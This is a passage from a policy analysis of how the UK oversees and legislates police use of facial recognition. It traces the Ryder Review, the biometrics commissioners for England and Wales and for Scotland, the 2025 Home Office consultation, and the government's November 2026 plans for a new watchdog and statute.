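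The two offices differ most in their independence. In England and Wales, the Home Secretary appoints the Commissioner and receives the Commissioner's reports. In Scotland, the monarch appoints the commissioner on the Scottish Parliament's nomination, and the commissioner answers only to that Parliament, which also funds the office. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* adds that the Scottish definition of biometric data covers images and recordings as well as DNA and fingerprints, and that people can complain to the commissioner about how police have handled their data.

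Ryder recommended the Scottish approach to enforcement before the Scottish code was in force, so he was relying on its design, not on results. That design has since shown a weakness. Police Scotland does not yet use LFR but wants to, and the Scottish Government calls the choice "an operational matter" for the force, subject to the code, data protection law and human rights law. O'Sullivan (2026), in *Scotland in 'perilous position' over police use of facial recognition tech*, reported that Webster, by then Commissioner for England and Wales, called the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation". Webster said that without an Act on LFR, Police Scotland would decide for itself what counted as necessary and proportionate. Plastow evidently sees the problem too, as he renewed his own call for legislation in September 2026 (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call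 for legislation*).

Scotland's experience supports Ryder's view that the technology needs both a well-designed overseer and a new statute, because even a commissioner with enforcement powers needs specific rules to enforce.

### The bill's fall and the empty office

The DPDI Bill ran out of time when the 2024 general election was called and never became law. The new government's replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, left out the clauses that would have abolished the Commissioner, so the office survived, at least formally.

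In practice it had already become much weaker. Sampson had agreed to stay on while the bill went through Parliament, but he left in October 2023, before the bill fell. An interim commissioner served until August 2024. The biometrics role was then vacant for just under a year and the camera role for longer, until Webster took up both on 1 November 2025, as Biometric Update reported.

LFR spread while the camera commissioner's post was vacant. During that time, the Met adopted the policy that the High Court later upheld, the Home Secretary promised more LFR vans, and the Croydon pilot began. A commissioner could not have stopped any of this, but could have inspected it and reported to Parliament. The method of appointment matters because a Home Secretary who wants police to use more LFR decides how quickly to fill the post responsible for scrutinising it.

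William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, had written the gap analysis with Fussey, so the government had given the office to someone who had argued publicly that its functions were worth keeping. Five weeks later it proposed to replace the office, this time with something stronger.

### The oversight body proposed in 2026

In December 2025 the Home Office opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, which proposed a body that would set standards, investigate misuse and enforce compliance. The new body would take over the work of both the Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work.

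The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supported responsible police use of facial recognition and welcomed the promise of clearer rules, but said data protection law "must remain central". Fussey and Webster had earlier called data protection alone too narrow a way to judge surveillance. The two positions are compatible if the new body works alongside the ICO, but police will then still answer to at least two regulators. Liberty asked for the new body to be truly independent, transparent and adequately resourced.

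On 4 November 2026 the government confirmed the plan. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says the body will "consolidate and expand" the existing oversight roles and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office's announcement that day, the body will also advise on standards, make recommendations to ministers about new technologies and be consulted on a new legal code for police. In extreme cases, if a force does not comply, the body could take enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction barring the force from using the technology.

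That is far more than the Commissioner could ever do, and it meets much of Recommendation 9. But an injunction is still a remote threat, because a judge would have to grant it, and only after a force had broken the rules. The Scottish commissioner can issue a compliance notice without going to a judge. The announcement mentions no lesser sanction, such as a notice or a fine, for the more common case of a force that drifts from the code.

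The enforcement power the government has described applies after deployment, whereas Ryder and the Ada Lovelace Institute both wanted scrutiny beforehand as well.

The Ethics Board was Ryder's main means of getting advice early, but the Home Office's announcement does not include one. An older body, the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group, does part of the job. According to its *annual report 2022 to 2024*, it advises the Home Office on biometric projects at an early stage and comments on their privacy assessments. Ryder wanted the Board to draw on the experience of this group and of police ethics panels in London and the West Midlands.

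The Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group is a poor substitute for the Board Ryder proposed. It mainly answers questions from the Home Office, and its members choose only about 30% of its work, according to its *annual report 2021 to 2022*. The Board would have advised police forces and other public bodies directly. The new watchdog will also give advice, but the announcement refers to recommendations to ministers. It doesn't mention any requirement for a police force to seek advice first, or to explain publicly why it disagrees.

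Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He was pleased that the body would have compliance powers and thought a single overseer should help to clear up a "cluttered" landscape. He had seen forces work differently at recent LFR deployments, which is a practical argument for an overseer with the authority to hold them all to one standard. Earlier in the year he had also hoped that reform would give the Commissioner's visits to forces a statutory basis, according to Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement 'issues,' welcomes centralization*.

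But he said the government had left out a lot. He asked which oversight arrangements would go into the Act and which into the code, which matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act. He asked who would decide whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable, a question close to the one Ryder had designed the Ethics Board to advise on. He also asked what audit powers the body would have, how it would coordinate with other regulators, and whether it would have enough money and specialist staff for its responsibilities. In 2023 he and Fussey had described surveillance oversight as overburdened and under-resourced, and the government has not yet published a budget for the body meant to fix this.

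## Whether a new law was needed and what it should contain

From 2021 until the 2024 election, Conservative governments maintained that existing law was enough to control police use of biometrics. Labour ministers then decided that a new law was needed, and the new watchdog will be part of it. The Home Office set out what the law would contain on 4 November 2026.

### The case against a statute

The legal framework that the government called comprehensive in March 2021 was a collection of general laws. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), which compares passing a new law with doing nothing, lists them. Police get their power to use LFR from the common law. The Human Rights Act limits how far they can intrude on private life, the Data Protection Act governs what they do with the data, and the Equality Act forbids discrimination. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act covers taking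 and keeping photographs, fingerprints and DNA. The surveillance camera code, the College of Policing's guidance and each force's own policy add more detailed rules.

A reasonable argument for relying on general laws was that they apply to a new technology from the day police first use it, whereas an Act about one device can be out of date within a few years. Kit Malthouse reasoned roughly this way when, as policing minister, he preferred to leave new technology to the courts.

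But the courts are slow to test police technology and often test only part of it. Bridges waited more than two and a half years for the Court of Appeal's ruling, and Thompson waited more than two years for the High Court's. Judges answer only the questions that claimants bring, which is why the High Court did not decide in Thompson's case whether the Met's policy was proportionate.

Ministers nevertheless kept to this position in July 2022, when they rejected most of what the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee had recommended that March. The committee had wanted an Act setting out general principles, with the detail in regulations, and a national body to certify new technologies before police used them. Biometric Update's *UK government rejects Lords police inquiry's biometrics tech recommendations* also describes a survey by Fraser Sampson, then the Commissioner, who was asking forces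 what surveillance cameras they had, where the equipment came from and how far they used facial recognition. His need for a survey suggests that oversight was not comprehensive, since he was the official responsible for the camera code.

The rejection came within weeks of the Ryder Review, so it is the best available evidence of what ministers then thought of Ryder's main recommendation. They had promised to consider his ten recommendations in due course, but are not known to have published a formal reply. The closest thing to one is a sentence in the Home Office consultation of December 2025, almost three and a half years later, which welcomes the review and two other reports but doesn't accept or reject any recommendation.

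### Why the government changed its position

Pressure from Parliament grew in 2024. In January the Lords committee wrote to the Home Secretary questioning the legal basis for LFR, and in November, after Labour took office, MPs debated police use of it in Westminster Hall. Diana Johnson, the new policing minister, held meetings with police, regulators, researchers, campaigners and companies. According to the Home Office, the consensus was that police use of facial recognition would benefit from a clearer, specific legal framework and simpler oversight.

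In May 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *An Eye on the Future*, a study of the guidance issued since Bridges, including the Met's LFR policy. It found that the guidance met only some of the Court of Appeal's requirements, which left the lawfulness of current use unclear, especially for permanent cameras. Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK* reports that the Institute wanted one legal framework for police, private surveillance and systems that infer emotions. In 2026 the High Court disagreed with part of the Institute's assessment, finding that the Met's policy limited officers' discretion enough, but its ruling did not resolve the Institute's doubt about permanent cameras.

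When Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, appeared before the Lords committee that July, one member said there was "a real question" about whether the cameras planned for Croydon were legal, and asked whether new rules would be statutory. According to Computer Weekly, Cooper replied that a new framework was needed to give forces the confidence to use the technology with the right standards in place. She did not say which kinds of facial recognition the framework would cover.

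The Home Office also had practical reasons to act. Its assessment mentions large volumes of letters from MPs, campaigners and the public asking for changes, and legal challenges to the department itself. The Home Office consultation gives the example of a Croydon resident who wants to understand why police may use live facial recognition (LFR) on their high street. They would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document, and the force's own policy, legal documents and impact assessments.

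Ministers did not necessarily share Ryder's view of the law. In her foreword to the consultation, Sarah Jones, Johnson's successor, said it was "clear there is a legal framework" for using facial recognition, but argued that police needed a more specific one to use it confidently at "significantly greater scale". She told MPs the same day that the government wanted to support adoption of the technology with a clearer framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025).

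Ryder wanted a statute because he thought police were violating people's rights, whereas ministers wanted one mainly so that police could do more. A law can serve both purposes, but the difference affects what goes into it. An Act could give police confidence while still permitting everything that forces already do.

The consultation's assessment of current law won support from outside government. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees that current law gives police too little confidence to use facial recognition where appropriate, and that the public cannot be confident that police are following clear standards.

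### What the consultation proposed

The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It covered LFR, retrospective searches and a newer method called operator-initiated facial recognition, in which an officer on the street uses a mobile app to check someone's face against images of people previously arrested. Two forces were using the app. Retrospective searches were far more common, with more than 25,000 a month on the Police National Database alone. The consultation left out covert surveillance, which has its own legislation.

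The Home Office asked whether the law should cover more than identification. One option was to include "inferential" technologies, which analyse a person's body or movements to work out their emotions or actions. The department's example was software that alerts police when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot. Inferential technologies are close to what Ryder called categorisation, which he wanted the statute to cover. Another option was to include object recognition, such as searching hours of CCTV footage for a particular jacket. Ministers also asked whether they should be able to extend the framework to new technologies without Parliament considering each one.

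The proposal would apply to far fewer organisations than Ryder's. It covered police forces, national agencies such as the National Crime Agency, and other public bodies, such as HM Revenue and Customs and the Environment Agency, when they enforce the law. Shops and nightclubs would stay under general data protection law, though ministers said they would consider whether other organisations should have "due regard" to the new framework.

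The central test was that any use should be demonstrably necessary and proportionate. Proportionality would depend on factors such as:

- how serious the harm was that police wanted to prevent or detect
- whether people had given their biometric data voluntarily
- whether the use was open or secret
- whether it happened in a public or private space
- whether it was live or retrospective.

The Home Office had not decided whether to make a minimum level of seriousness a condition of using LFR. A high threshold would stop police from using it to look for people wanted for minor offences, while a list of factors to weigh would leave that judgment to the force.

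A less noticed question was whether police should be allowed to search other government databases when their own records could not identify someone. The government keeps passport data, including facial images, for 80 years. Police currently search images of people they have arrested, so adding passport photographs would extend the searches to millions of people who have never been suspected of a crime. The November 2026 announcement does not mention these searches.

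### The plans of November 2026

The government had promised a response within 12 weeks, but published it almost 38 weeks after the consultation closed. It had received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It also had a public opinion survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. Two in three supported police use of facial recognition, and many respondents worried about misuse and false identification.

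The Home Office response promises a statutory framework with "specific powers and obligations" for those authorised to use the technology. That goes beyond tidying up the existing rules, because police would have a power from Parliament instead of relying on the common law. The main parts of the plan, apart from the watchdog, compare with Ryder's recommendations like this:

| Subject | Ryder, 2022 | Government plan, November 2026 |
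|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | A new statute on biometrics | New statutory powers and duties |
| When police may use it | Published assessment of necessity and proportionality before any use | Use must be intelligence-led and proportionate |
| Bias | Equality assessment and accuracy checks before any use | Independent testing for bias by age, gender or race |
| Detailed police rules | Legally binding code on LFR | Statutory code that all forces must follow |
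| Other public bodies | Covered for all uses | Covered for law enforcement and some safeguarding |
| Private users | Covered by the statute and by codes | Separate code for businesses using it to tackle crime |

The new test for police use is the least clear of these. In its announcement, the Home Office says "intelligence led" means that police will use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". On a loose reading, this would rule out very little, because wanted people could be present in almost any busy town centre. The Met's policy, which the High Court upheld, already sets tighter limits on location. But if the Act required specific intelligence every time, it could rule out routine use in hotspots and make permanent cameras hard to justify. The wording of this clause may therefore affect how much police scan the public more than the rest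 of the framework does.

Independent testing for bias is a firmer commitment, and it addresses Ryder's point that a force cannot simply accept the supplier's word. The announcement gives no threshold for how large a difference between groups would make a system fail. The code or existing equality law would have to cover any bias in how police choose locations or watchlists. EconoTimes reports that the government also wants systems to be properly evaluated, based on sound science and kept under review.

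William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan to include other public services, but asked what the measures of necessity and proportionality would look like and how national standards would emerge. The government has not yet answered these questions in a bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, quoted by Statewatch, promised that the Police Reform Bill would make clear "when use of these technologies can be justified". On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to lay the bill before Parliament. When the consultation opened, the Home Office said that any new law would take about two years to pass, according to Computer Weekly. On that estimate, a law would pass at the end of 2027 at the earliest, more than five years after Ryder called a statute urgent.

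### Shops and other private users

The biggest change between the consultation and the response concerned private users. Big Brother Watch (2026) pointed out that facial recognition had spread through the private sector as well as the police without specific legislation. Many respondents thought it made little sense to regulate only the police. Page, in *Two cameras, two rules*, criticised the consultation's narrow focus and argued for consistent standards in public spaces. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted the law to be based on a tool's function and purpose, so that it would cover private users such as shops as well as public bodies such as local councils and the Department for Work and Pensions. PROBabLE Futures (2026), an academic project at Northumbria University, said that leaving out private organisations engaged in crime prevention would exclude "equally intrusive activities".

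The case for applying the same rules to police and shops is strong because a shopper may walk past a police camera and then a shop's camera within a minute, and both may be used to look for suspected thieves. The shop's watchlist can include people whom no court has convicted. There is a reasonable argument for different rules, since a shop has no police powers of arrest and human rights law mainly binds public authorities. But a mistaken match can still get someone thrown out of a shop and publicly accused of theft.

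The government responded with a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime, meant to ensure that they use it responsibly and in a way that complements police work. Webster asked how anyone would enforce the code, a fair question because the announcement gives the watchdog the job of overseeing police. The announcement also does not mention data sharing between shops and police, for which Ryder specifically wanted rules, and this gap will grow as they cooperate more.

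The plan would leave out many private uses. It covers law enforcement, some safeguarding and crime prevention by businesses. As the government has described it, the plan does not appear to cover employers who score job applicants' faces or schools that scan children in lunch queues, so both would still be subject only to general laws such as data protection.

### What belongs in the Act and what in a code

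Almost everyone involved now wants legislation, including police leaders and the technology industry's trade body, techUK. They disagree about how much Parliament should decide itself. The Home Office assessment says the framework should be flexible in both its content and how ministers can update it, and suggests this could happen "outside of statute" through codes, guidance and the oversight body.

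The consultation gives a good reason to keep technical detail out of an Act. Parliament's rules on police photographs date from before computers could match faces quickly and accurately, and they "have not stood the test of time". A match threshold written into an Act could become outdated in the same way. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) proposed putting general rules, oversight and key safeguards in the Act and detailed rules in secondary legislation. He had argued in 2023 that ministers could fix the gaps without an Act, so his later proposal accepts a larger role for Parliament.

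Civil society groups distrust codes because a later government can weaken them with much less scrutiny than an Act. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a group of digital rights organisations sent the Home Office a joint statement on the human rights protections they considered "minimum, necessary". They wanted these safeguards in the Act itself. The history of the surveillance camera code gives them some support, since the DPDI Bill would have repealed the duty to publish that code about ten years after Parliament created that duty.

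The safeguards Liberty wanted included independent approval and a short list of permitted purposes, such as preventing an imminent threat to life. Liberty (2026) welcomed the King's Speech commitment in May but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. Webster (2026), in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, also wanted prior authorisation for high-risk uses. PROBabLE Futures wanted this too, and said police should use only certified technology.

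Ryder wanted both an Act and codes, so his review does not settle the argument for either side. The Bridges judgment is more helpful. The court found that two questions had been left too open, whom to look for and where. The public has most at stake in these questions, and they do not change when a supplier releases better software. It would make sense for Parliament to settle them in the Act, along with who must approve a deployment, and to leave accuracy thresholds and testing methods to a code.

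MPs can examine these questions again in an inquiry that opened on 25 November, described in the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). It will look at how police use new technologies, including LFR, and whether they bring the promised benefits. Its scope is much wider than biometrics and includes AI that sorts non-emergency calls, as well as government plans to buy technology nationally through a new National Police Service.

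### Who has cited the Ryder Review

At least five documents from government, academics, campaigners and the Scottish commissioner cite the review, but they use it for quite different purposes.

| Document | Kind | What it cites the review for |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's statement, 2022 | Official, Scotland | Its favourable comments on Scotland's framework |
| Gikay's article, 2023 | Academic | An example of calls for a moratorium or prohibition |
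| Home Office consultation, 2025 | Official, UK | A "recent" report that ministers welcome |
| Gikay's submission, 2026 | Academic | A call for a blanket prohibition, which it was not |
| Big Brother Watch's submission, 2026 | Campaign | One of several studies that found the law unfit for purpose |

The Home Office citation matters most because it comes from the department writing the law. It shows that officials knew of the review, but not that the review changed their minds. In the options assessment, the Home Office supported its case for legislation by pointing to Bridges, Johnson's meetings and a survey of public attitudes, and did not mention Ryder in the text.

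The consultation also welcomed *An Eye on the Future* and a 2024 report from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. Two of the three reports, the Ryder Review and *An Eye on the Future*, came out of the Ada Lovelace Institute's work. The Ada Lovelace Institute had commissioned Ryder and kept pressing for a law after ministers let the review drop. Its long campaign is therefore a more plausible influence on the government than the review alone, though the effects of both are difficult to separate from those of the court cases and the change of government.
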